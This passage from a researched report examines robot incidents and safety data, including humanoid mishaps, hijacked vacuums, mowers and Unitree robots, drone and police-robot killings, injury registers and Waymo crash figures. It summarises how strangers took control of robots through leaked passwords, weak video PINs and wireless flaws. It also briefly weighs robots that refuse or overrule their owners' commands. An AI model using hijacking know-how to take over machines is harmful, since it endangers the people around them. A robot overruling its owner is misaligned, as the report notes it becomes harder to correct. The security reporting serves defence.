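The Cruise case also shows that first accounts can be incomplete. Cruise initially told reporters that the car had braked, but the dragging became public only weeks later. Anyone classifying the case in the first few days would have attributed it to a human driver's crime and not to the robotaxi. The correction came from the car's logs, and outsiders learned what was in them only because regulators and commissioned investigators pressed the matter.

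### Humanoids in front of cameras

Four incidents in the summer of 2026 drew attention to humanoids. The evidence about them is much poorer, mostly short videos and news reports about those videos.

In June a humanoid robot kicked a child at an event in China. The robot was reportedly under remote control. If so, the problem was an operator's mistake or bad judgement, and a child standing within the robot's reach.

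In August a robot malfunctioned at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) describes a video of it lying on the exhibition floor, repeatedly moving its arms and legs, while staff try to control it. The article attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction, reportedly a lost connection to the remote controller, and mentions no injuries. It cites no statement from the manufacturer, so the lost connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

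Losing a radio link is an ordinary event that designers can plan for, typically by making the robot stop when the signal disappears. This robot kept moving, perhaps because its balance software was still making it attempt to stand, which would look like thrashing if it couldn't get its feet under it. The usual reason for not cutting the power is that the robot might fall, but this one was already on the floor. The staff still struggled to shut it down, which suggests either that it had no independent stop or that nobody could safely reach it, and the video cannot show which.

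*Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), from the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, covers two incidents from September. In one, which it reports citing Reuters, a humanoid at a demonstration in China kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged another kick and was unhurt. The robot then finished with a gesture like a bow or a martial-arts pose.

The robot bowed after kicking the developer, so it was probably playing through a fixed martial-arts routine, and he was standing where one of the kicks landed. If so, he was in much the same position as a worker inside an industrial robot's fence, and the robot wasn't targeting him any more than a welding arm would. This is an inference from the footage, and a log of the robot's commands could disprove it. The more practical problem is that the developer was holding the remote control within the robot's reach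 and lost it when he needed it. After the 1984 death, Sanderson and colleagues had recommended placing control panels outside the area a robot can reach.

The other September case took place in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, where a humanoid called Syoma was used as an attraction and technology consultant. Security cameras recorded a customer walking up and pushing it. Shortly afterwards the robot moved towards him and made several kick-like movements until employees stopped it. People on social media compared the scene to the *Terminator* films.

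Adevărul notes that the recording does not show the robot deciding to attack anyone, and that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain the movements. Rapid steps to recover from a shove could also look like kicks from some angles. If an employee was controlling the robot, that person used it to lash out at a customer, and if it was playing a routine, the incident came from bad luck and bad design. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the robot was rogue in the narrow sense.

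### How accidents come to notice

A well-investigated accident can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Before 1984, a small die-casting company probably would not have realized that a post meant to restrain a robot could kill someone behind the robot. One such case is enough to justify changing a design, because the mechanism will work the same way at the next site. Japan rewrote its rules after Urada's death without waiting for a large sample of accidents, which seems to have been right.

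These accounts don't show how often such accidents happen. Estimating a rate requires knowing how many robots were running and for how long, and having some confidence that most accidents were recorded. Neither condition held in the early 1980s. Kawaguchi and colleagues knew of dozens of accidents and near misses but had few official reports to work from, since accident forms had no category for robots and many cases were probably filed under other machinery. They add that large car makers had learned a lot from their own mishaps but did not publish them. CDC overlooked a death that had led to a $10 million verdict, so less expensive accidents were presumably missed too. National registers and crash databases are better sources for rates, although they also have gaps.

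Viral video selects cases in almost the opposite way. An incident has to happen in front of a camera to spread, and it helps if the machine has arms and legs. Williams lay undiscovered for half an hour, and the sound of a hose alerted the die-casting operator's neighbour, so neither death would have produced a clip. The humanoids in Beijing and Saratov became famous although neither report mentions an injury.

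People then add motives when they retell the incidents. Social media users said the robot in Beijing had "gone wild", and the kicks in Saratov are easy to see as revenge because they followed a push. A factory arm that swings into a worker after a valve fails can hit much harder, but few people would call it angry. Reports that include the operator, the control mode and the maker's explanation appear later than the clip, and fewer people see them.

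The number of clips is a poor guide to whether humanoids are becoming more dangerous. It will probably rise even if each robot becomes safer, because more robots will be working in shops and exhibition halls around people with phones.

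## Hijacked robots and robots used to do harm

In most of the accidents above, nobody intended harm. But people have also deliberately used working robots to harm others, either by hijacking other people's machines or by using their own to kill. In these cases, the robot may have no mechanical fault, and its model may have interpreted its inputs correctly.

### The Ecovacs takeovers

Over about a week in May 2024, strangers took control of at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in American homes. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from one investigation by ABC News in Australia, so the many articles retelling it add little confirmation. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his vacuum making noises like a broken radio signal and saw in its app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began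 moving again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his wife and 13-year-old son, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). On the same day, an intruder chased a dog around a Los Angeles house with another X2. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* adds that five days later an intruder shouted slurs through a third robot, in El Paso, until its owners unplugged it.

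None of these accounts mentions an injury, and a vacuum cleaner is too small to do much physical harm. Swenson worried more about the camera, because the robot was kept on the same floor as the bathroom where his younger children shower.

The person controlling the Swensons' robot remotely made it start again after its owner tried to correct it, so to anyone in the room the robot would have appeared to meet the persistence test. This is a good reason to find out who is sending a robot its commands before concluding that it has a goal. Swenson ended the episode by switching the robot off and putting it in the garage.

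Security researchers had warned Ecovacs about serious flaws in its robots about six months earlier. PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* recounts that in August 2024, after the takeovers but before ABC's report, the company said users did not need to "worry excessively". Its support staff told Swenson that he had probably suffered "credential stuffing", in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. Ecovacs also told ABC that it had no evidence that its own systems had been breached, and that it had blocked a single source responsible for a 90-fold surge in log-in attempts.

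The intruders may well have used reused passwords to get into the accounts. But Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* notes that the video feed had a second check, which should have kept out even someone with a stolen password, and that researchers had found this check inadequate. Customers' reuse of passwords and the maker's poor security could both have contributed.

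The repairs took until the end of the year. In November, Ecovacs's *Bluetooth Remote Code Execution (BLE RCE) Vulnerability in Deebot Product Series* (2024) announced patches for eight models against a flaw that let someone nearby take over the robot. A fix for the video feed followed in December and also covered the company's robot lawnmowers, according to Ecovacs's *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (2024). Neither advisory connects its flaw to the events of May, so it remains unclear how the intruders got in. Members of the same small group of researchers then reported further flaws, which Ecovacs had patched on all affected models by July 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no public exploitation of those later flaws, according to its *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*.

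### Larger fleets and a heavier machine

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new vacuum cleaner, a Romo made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a games controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched and listened inside strangers' homes and compiled their floor plans, but he reported the flaw instead. Azdoufal had used an AI coding assistant, and Lichtenberg argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit weaknesses. This is plausible, but Azdoufal's case doesn't illustrate it well because he is a professional software engineer.

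DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that its staff found the problem in late January, that two outside researchers then reported it too, and that updates have fully resolved it. The sequence seems to have been messier. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw was fixed, but shortly afterward Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reachable, including the journalist's own review unit. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI later confirmed paying an unnamed researcher $30,000 for a single discovery. DJI also says the Romo holds three security certifications, but if it already held them in January, they were weak evidence that it was secure.

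A hijacked lawnmower is more worrying than a hijacked vacuum cleaner. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could take control of Yarbo yard robots. He plotted more than 11,000 of them on a live map and could read their owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations, according to TechRadar. In a demonstration, he hijacked a mower that weighed 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, says he drove it from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge in the United States. The entry is AI-generated and gives conflicting accounts of who was lying in the mower's path, so it is a poor source for how close the machine came.

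Yarbo apologised and temporarily disabled the remote connection it used for diagnosing faults. It has since announced two rounds of fixes and says the second tightened control over messages between its servers and the machines. An official warning, CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), confirms that an attacker could potentially have sent operational commands to the fleet. Remote diagnosis is useful to customers, who would otherwise have to ship a very heavy machine back for repair. It also gives attackers a way in from another continent, which they did not have with the die-casting robot of 1984.

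### Flaws in Unitree's robots

The Chinese company Unitree sells robot dogs and humanoids, which can do more physically than a vacuum cleaner can. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the security company Recorded Future, collects the flaws that researchers have found in these robots. The report is meant to alarm the kind of firm that buys Recorded Future's threat intelligence, so it is more useful as a guide to the original disclosures than as a measure of the danger.

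One of the two main disclosures in 2025 concerned an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. It could have let an outsider locate these robots anywhere in the world, watch through the cameras of those online and, in some cases, take full control. The other concerned a vulnerability that its discoverers named UniPwn, which affected the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1, R1 and H1 humanoids. Someone within radio range could gain complete control of a robot, and the compromise could then spread wirelessly to other robots nearby. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Recorded Future does not estimate how many robots were exposed.

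Researchers have also used this kind of access to make a robot move. They took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and bypassed its normal controller. Demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, showed one hijacked robot passing the attack to others that were not in active use. These were all demonstrations, and the only malicious hijacking that Recorded Future cites is the Ecovacs case. Recorded Future still calls a major incident with a physical effect "almost certain" within ten years, without explaining how it reached that confidence.

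Researchers also reported that the G1 sends data from its sensors to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. Recorded Future says in its main text that this data could include audio and video, but says in an illustration caption that it does. If the robot does this by design, the owner may need protection from the maker, which better defences against outsiders would not provide.

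### Exposed machines and actual intrusions

These cases show that strangers could gain access to large numbers of robots, and that in 2024 some of them used that access to frighten people. The cases are a bad basis for estimating how often this happens. About 7,000 Romos and more than 11,000 Yarbos were exposed, but there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously taking over either model. For Ecovacs, three takeovers are known, but there is no count of the robots at risk.

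The Ecovacs owners noticed because the intruders shouted at them. Swenson thought he had been lucky, since someone who wanted to watch his family could have done so silently, and Gizmodo likewise notes how many intrusions nobody ever discovers. An inspector eventually investigates a worker's death at a factory, but an owner may see no sign that a stranger has switched on a robot's camera, though the maker's server logs might show it. DJI searched its records and concluded that the activity it observed was "primarily" security researchers' testing, with no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot check it, and "primarily" leaves some activity unexplained.

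The disclosures also depend on which robots researchers choose to examine. Every Ecovacs advisory comes from work by Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, and Makris worked on UniPwn before he turned to lawnmowers. A brand with no published flaws may be secure, or these researchers may not have examined it yet. A rise or fall in reports of hijackable robots will therefore probably reflect researchers' attention as well as the quality of the machines.

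### Dallas, 2016

Robots' rightful operators have already used them to kill people. On 7 July 2016 a gunman shot dead five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. This was probably the first time an American police force had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

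Officers steered the machine and chose when to set off the explosion. It did what they wanted and exercised no judgement of its own, so under ISO's vocabulary it may count only as a robotic device. Its maker had sold it for bomb disposal and the police used it to deliver a bomb, but a manufacturer's intended purpose is not a legal limit on use. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers. Whether the killing was justified has no bearing on how the robot should be classified.

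Whether police may use a robot to kill can depend on the city. San Francisco's supervisors voted in late 2022 to allow it in extreme situations, then reversed themselves about a week later after protests.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Libyan case is more often cited as the moment when robots began killing on their own. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during fighting near Tripoli the year before, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it strikes. According to the panel, such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator.

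The panel described what the Kargu-2 was programmed to do, but it did not show that one had chosen its own target in this battle, and it did not attribute a particular death to one. Many news reports nonetheless called this the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel's phrase "remotely engaged" could also describe a person watching through the drone's camera and ordering the attack. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the company had advertised autonomous functions. Without logs or wreckage that show which mode the drone was in, it remains unknown whether it chose its own target.

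Even if the drone did select its targets, it would still have been carrying out its users' intention to hit retreating soldiers, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to call it off. The serious question would be whether its software could tell a fighting soldier from a surrendering one or from a civilian driver. If it could not, a strike on the wrong person would result from the software's error as well as from people's decision to launch the drone.

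### Obedient robots and the choice of remedy

Journalists readily call hijacked robots rogue. Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities* describes the vacuum in Los Angeles as chasing the dog "after going rogue", although somebody was driving it. In a hypothetical scenario from Recorded Future, intruders send a command to humanoids in a munitions factory, and the press reports "rogue robots moving autonomously". The OECD's monitor similarly classifies the Romo's security flaw as a malfunction of an AI system (*Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, 2026), though the vacuums' navigation worked as it should.

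A hijacked robot is rogue in the broad sense, but a robot that harms someone on its owner's orders is harder to call rogue. Neither breaking the law nor defying the maker is enough, since the first test would include a getaway car and the second would include a vacuum licensed for household use but used in a shop. The maker's wishes seem to matter mainly where they protect other people, as in the 2022 pledge by six robot companies, including Unitree, not to arm their general-purpose robots. Calling a robot rogue because its owner armed it is therefore defensible, but it directs attention to the machine when it was the owner who did wrong.

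The label matters because it suggests a remedy. The remedy for hijacking by strangers is security, which means quick patches, strict checks on who may send commands, and a maker that responds to researchers' warnings before break-ins happen. Security would have made no difference in Dallas, because the police themselves used the robot to deliver the explosive, so anyone who objects to such killings needs rules for the police.

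Robots that refuse harmful orders could in principle help both when a robot is hijacked and when its owner misuses it. A robot might refuse to drive at a person no matter who gives the order, and researchers have begun to test in the laboratory whether AI models refuse harmful commands. But a robot can only overrule strangers if it can tell them apart from its owner, and a robot that overrules its owner is harder to correct when it is wrong. Makers are also reluctant to take responsibility for preventing misuse. DJI's drones long refused to take off in restricted areas such as those around airports, but in January 2025 the company replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, arguing that the operator is responsible.

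An intruder with complete control of a robot may also be able to remove its software restrictions. A protective stop that nobody can switch off over a network would still protect a bystander from a hijacked mower, but it would not prevent the intruder from using the mower's camera.

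## Injury registers and robotaxi crash records

A workplace death in the United States normally produces written records, whether or not anyone filmed it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. It usually requires two documents to confirm that a death was work-related.

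### Deaths in American workplaces

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in the census over 26 years. The census has no code for robots, so Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, searched the short description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He then read every match to confirm that a robot had played a part. He included deaths in which a robot's arm knocked someone into another machine or someone fell while repairing a robot, but excluded those in which the word "robot" appeared only because the victim's job normally involved one.

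In 32 of the 41 cases (78%), according to the description, a robot touched the victim while moving under its own power. Stationary robots account for 34 deaths (83%) and mobile ones for seven. At least 24 people died during maintenance, and half of those were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne describes most of the deaths as workers being struck, but the injury codes suggest that more were crushed, much as the die-casting operator was in 1984. Under those codes, 25 deaths are classed as "caught in or compressed by" equipment and only five as "struck by" it.

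The 41 deaths meet the harm test, but the descriptions are too short to show how many of the 32 robots left their intended bounds by malfunctioning and how many were following their programs. Layne doesn't try to estimate either number.

Layne thinks he missed some deaths because a description might not mention the robot, or might use a word he did not search for, such as "manipulator". The count was steady, with 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 over roughly the same period. If American factories followed anything like that trend, the risk per robot fell considerably. The bureau also allowed longer descriptions from 2011, which should have made later deaths easier to find, so the real fall may be larger.

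### Why the count fell from 61 to 41

In a press release, NIOSH (2017) announced 61 robot-related deaths for 1992–2015. Layne counted 41 over a period two years longer. The press release gives no method, but ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), an article in a safety trade magazine, says the 61 came from the same census Layne used. Layne does not mention the earlier figure, and NIOSH's current overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, gives 41 without explaining the change.

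The most likely explanation is that the earlier search counted deaths that Layne's second reading would have removed. Keyword searches can easily pick up such cases. *Accident Search Results*, from the public database of the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, lists an April 2023 death titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes" under the keyword "Robot". NIOSH may instead have used a broader definition of a robot in 2017. Either way, a choice that NIOSH never published changed the total by a third, and 41 is probably a better figure to quote than 61.

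### Injuries that did not kill

Deaths are too few to show much about ordinary injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents involving robots from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must file with OSHA. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries in 54 accidents, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27 injuries in 23 accidents, mainly broken legs and feet.

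Mobile robots were involved in 30% of these accidents but only 17% of the deaths in Layne's study. Mobile robots may be becoming more common, or their accidents may be less likely to be fatal than those involving other robots. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of harm, so the gap is not strong evidence for either explanation.

A much larger set of cases comes from insurance claims. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, started with 2,399 claims that matched a list of keywords. Three reviewers read each one and found that 1,076 involved a robot. Most injuries were minor, with 85% of claims covering only medical care or at most a week off work. Six people were permanently unable to work, and one claim was for a death.

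Many of these claims have nothing to do with a robot misbehaving. About a fifth were for overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases the robot had no power, and in 165 the worker bumped into an object. The two categories that best fit injury by a dangerous machine, being struck by something and being caught in something, make up 445 claims, or 41%, and even those include injuries from objects other than the robot.

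Suresh and colleagues also report that 76% of the claims involved "collaborative" robots. The label seems to cover almost any job in which a person and a robot worked on the same task, including ordinary welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show that arms designed to work without fences cause most injuries. The claims go back to 2001, before the safety standards the researchers cite for such arms, which date from 2012 and 2016. Only 14% of the claims clearly mention a cage and 31% clearly mention its absence, while the rest don't provide enough information to tell.

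Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for more than a week off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, but they could not calculate claim rates because they had no reliable employee counts. Their data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include some of the heaviest users of robots. Layne found six deaths in Ohio in 1992–2017, whereas the insurance data contain one for 2001–2020. The periods only partly overlap, but the difference suggests that the insurance data leave out some of the worst accidents.

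### Korean accidents and surgical robots

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) draws on government statistics and investigation reports to study 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. In 52% of them a robot trapped or crushed part of someone's body, and 36% were collisions. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents. Another 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but typically during an unusual task, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the machine properly. The American deaths follow the same pattern.

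The researchers attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous area, and 132 to unsafe conditions. The category closest to a rogue robot has 35 cases and combines worker mistakes with robot malfunctions. Another 26 cases involved breakdowns or faulty repairs. Even if all 61 were malfunctions, which is unlikely, they would be about a sixth of the total. Some malfunctions may be in other categories, though, because someone writing an accident report can blame a worker for standing in the wrong place without recording whether the robot's arm moved correctly.

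Lee and colleagues also say that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. They do not adjust for the number of robots, and South Korea uses an unusually large number for its size. They do not report deaths separately, so their data can't be combined with Layne's. They also mistakenly list 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, which is before the study period begins.

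Surgical robots have their own register because American manufacturers and hospitals report problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 reports for 2000–2013, including 144 of deaths and 1,391 of injuries. About three-quarters described device malfunctions. The deaths are not directly comparable with the 41 factory deaths, because surgery has risks without any robot and a report does not establish that the robot caused the harm. Because a surgeon steers the instruments throughout, the register is useful for finding broken parts and bad designs but much less useful for judging machines that choose their own movements.

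### Robotaxis and human drivers

Self-driving taxis have an accurate measure of use, which all these registers lack. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the company's published percentages.

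| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected with human drivers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which include other drivers hitting a robotaxi from behind. Waymo's advantage is smallest for these collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections and 93% for crashes that injure pedestrians.

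Waymo calculated these figures itself and has an obvious interest in the result. The crash data come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that others can check which crashes it included. The human benchmark comes from police records and is the weaker half of the comparison. Waymo staff and their co-authors describe the method in academic papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles.

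Waymo assumes that human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

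Another adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It has a large effect in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had. If a reader distrusts that benchmark and excludes San Francisco, the reduction across the other four cities is still about 73%.

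The serious-injury figure rests on only three crashes. The long-run average for that distance could be nearly nine and still produce three by chance, but even nine would be less than a sixth of the 58 expected with human drivers. A bigger problem is that Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and it leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If a handful of the unknown cases were serious, the count could double or triple, though it would take dozens to remove the difference from human drivers.

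Independent support for the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is limited. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI back the claim, but both are journalism, not academic research. Waymo also quotes the head of research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, but he praises the company for publishing its data and does not endorse its conclusions.

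The comparison seems good enough to reject the idea that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than the average driver on city streets. It is weaker evidence of how they compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, because the average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles. The benchmark also excludes freeways. The comparison covers only Waymo, and its record can't be generalized to all robotaxis, as the Cruise accident in San Francisco shows.

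### Breaking traffic law without hurting anyone

Crash rates leave out traffic violations that don't lead to a crash. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses, including one while a pupil was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said in December 2025 that nobody had been hurt, and recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars.

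The repair may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the reported violations happened after the company said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the NTSB opened its own inquiry earlier in the year into how the cars behave around school buses. Both agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

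These cars were outside their intended bounds, since the law requires them to stop and Waymo wants them to obey it. They kept failing to stop after the company tried to correct them, but they repeated the same mistake in the same situation, which suggests that the fix was incomplete rather than that the cars were pursuing a goal.

Waymo issued several other recalls in 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes a spring recall of 3,791 vehicles, after an empty robotaxi slowed but did not stop for a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 known incidents, in Phoenix and San Francisco.

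In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over a series of construction-zone incidents, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. It filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem but had not finished a remedy. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

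In the flooding recall, regulators estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, as one would expect when every car runs the same software. Human drivers, by contrast, make their mistakes separately. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail together because they share a flaw. A fleet can have an excellent record for years and still be vulnerable as a whole to a situation that none of its cars has met. Shared software also lets the operator fix or withdraw every car quickly. Waymo imposed weather restrictions on the day of the flooding incident and later took its whole fleet off the freeways, so these cars were breaking rules but were still under the company's control.

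### Deaths per robot

Nobody keeps a comparable record of miles or hours for factory robots, so turning Layne's count into a rate takes guesswork. Layne counted 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year, but doesn't say how many robots were in use in the United States, and that number grew throughout the period. If the average were 150,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 26 × 150,000 = 3.9 million robot-years, where a robot-year is one robot in service for one year. Dividing 41 by 3.9 million gives about 1 death per 95,000 robot-years.

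The estimated death rate depends on the assumed number of robots. An average of 100,000 robots would give 1 death per 63,000 robot-years, and an average of 250,000 would give 1 per 159,000. Missed deaths would make the true rate higher. If the 150,000 figure covers only fixed industrial arms, excluding the seven deaths involving mobile robots would make the rate lower. The estimate is therefore probably accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a rough comparison with a newer kind of machine.

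### What a clean record can prove

Humanoids pose a different statistical problem, because there may be no deaths to count. A record without deaths only puts an upper limit on the risk, and that limit falls as the robots accumulate years of operation. Suppose each robot independently has the same small probability *p* of killing someone in a year. The probability of no deaths in *n* robot-years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so if *p* were above 3/*n*, the chance of at least one death would be more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three and treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the risk.

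Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, based on no such crashes in 8.6 million miles. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Average human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance and could have none by luck. Waymo also reports none in Los Angeles, where its cars had driven 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15, so the Los Angeles record is evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

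China has reportedly given identity codes to about 28,000 humanoids, which is a possible starting point for estimating their death rate. The figure is unconfirmed, and some of the registered robots may be broken or sitting in warehouses or showrooms. If all 28,000 had run for a full year and none had killed anyone, the upper bound would be 3/28,000, or about 1 death per 9,300 robot-years. If only a tenth had been in regular use, it would be about 1 per 930.

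The bound of 1 in 9,300 is about ten times the illustrative rate for American factory robots. A record of 28,000 robot-years without a death would therefore be compatible with humanoids being much safer than factory arms, equally dangerous or several times more dangerous. If humanoids were exactly as deadly as factory arms, they would cause 0.3 deaths on average over that many robot-years, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly three in four. Showing with 95% confidence that humanoids are no deadlier than factory arms would take about 285,000 robot-years without a death. A fleet of 28,000 would need about ten years to accumulate that many, and a growing fleet would need less.

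A record with no deaths can rule out the most alarming claims, such as humanoids killing one person every thousand robot-years, provided that most of the registered machines were running. It can't show that humanoids are as safe as the machines already in factories. The record also depends on someone noticing and reporting any death. The American census covers only deaths at work, so it would miss a humanoid that killed its owner's child at home.

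A robot-year is also a crude unit because it ignores how many hours a robot runs and who is near it. A factory arm may work two shifts a day behind a fence, with trained adults nearby, while a humanoid may perform for an hour a week as its handlers keep the audience back. If most humanoids spend their time in laboratories and at exhibitions, their record is weak evidence of how they would behave in a kitchen with a toddler.

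The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Thousands of robots that share a model are more like one design tested many times in similar conditions than thousands of separate trials. If a flaw appears only on wet floors, and none of the robots has walked on one, adding more robots to the same dry exhibition halls won't reveal it. A software update can also introduce a new flaw, and the robot-years from before the update would then count for much less.

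## Crash tests and the force a robot can deliver

Injury registers take years to collect enough data to be useful, and few humanoids have been in regular use that long. Crash tests can be done sooner because they require only a robot, a dummy and a collision at a known speed. They measure how badly a robot could hurt the person it hits, whether the collision was caused by a broken valve, a hijacker or a bad decision by an AI model. They do not measure how often such collisions happen.

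### How engineers measure injury

Doctors and car-safety engineers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which has seven levels from no injury to death. Crash-test dummies don't get injured, so engineers record the accelerations, forces and deflections in a dummy's head, neck and chest and convert them into severity indices. They then use data on human injuries to link each index to a probability of harm.

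The best-known index is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂

Here *a* is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end times, in seconds, of the part of the impact that gives the highest score. In the version used for the robot tests below, that part can last up to 36 milliseconds. A steady 50 g for 10 milliseconds scores 0.01 × 50^2.5, or about 177. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it. Car regulators have traditionally set the limit at 1,000.

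*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reports that two early robotics studies entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. That mistake multiplies the injury score by about 300, enough to make a mild knock look fatal.

### Free impacts

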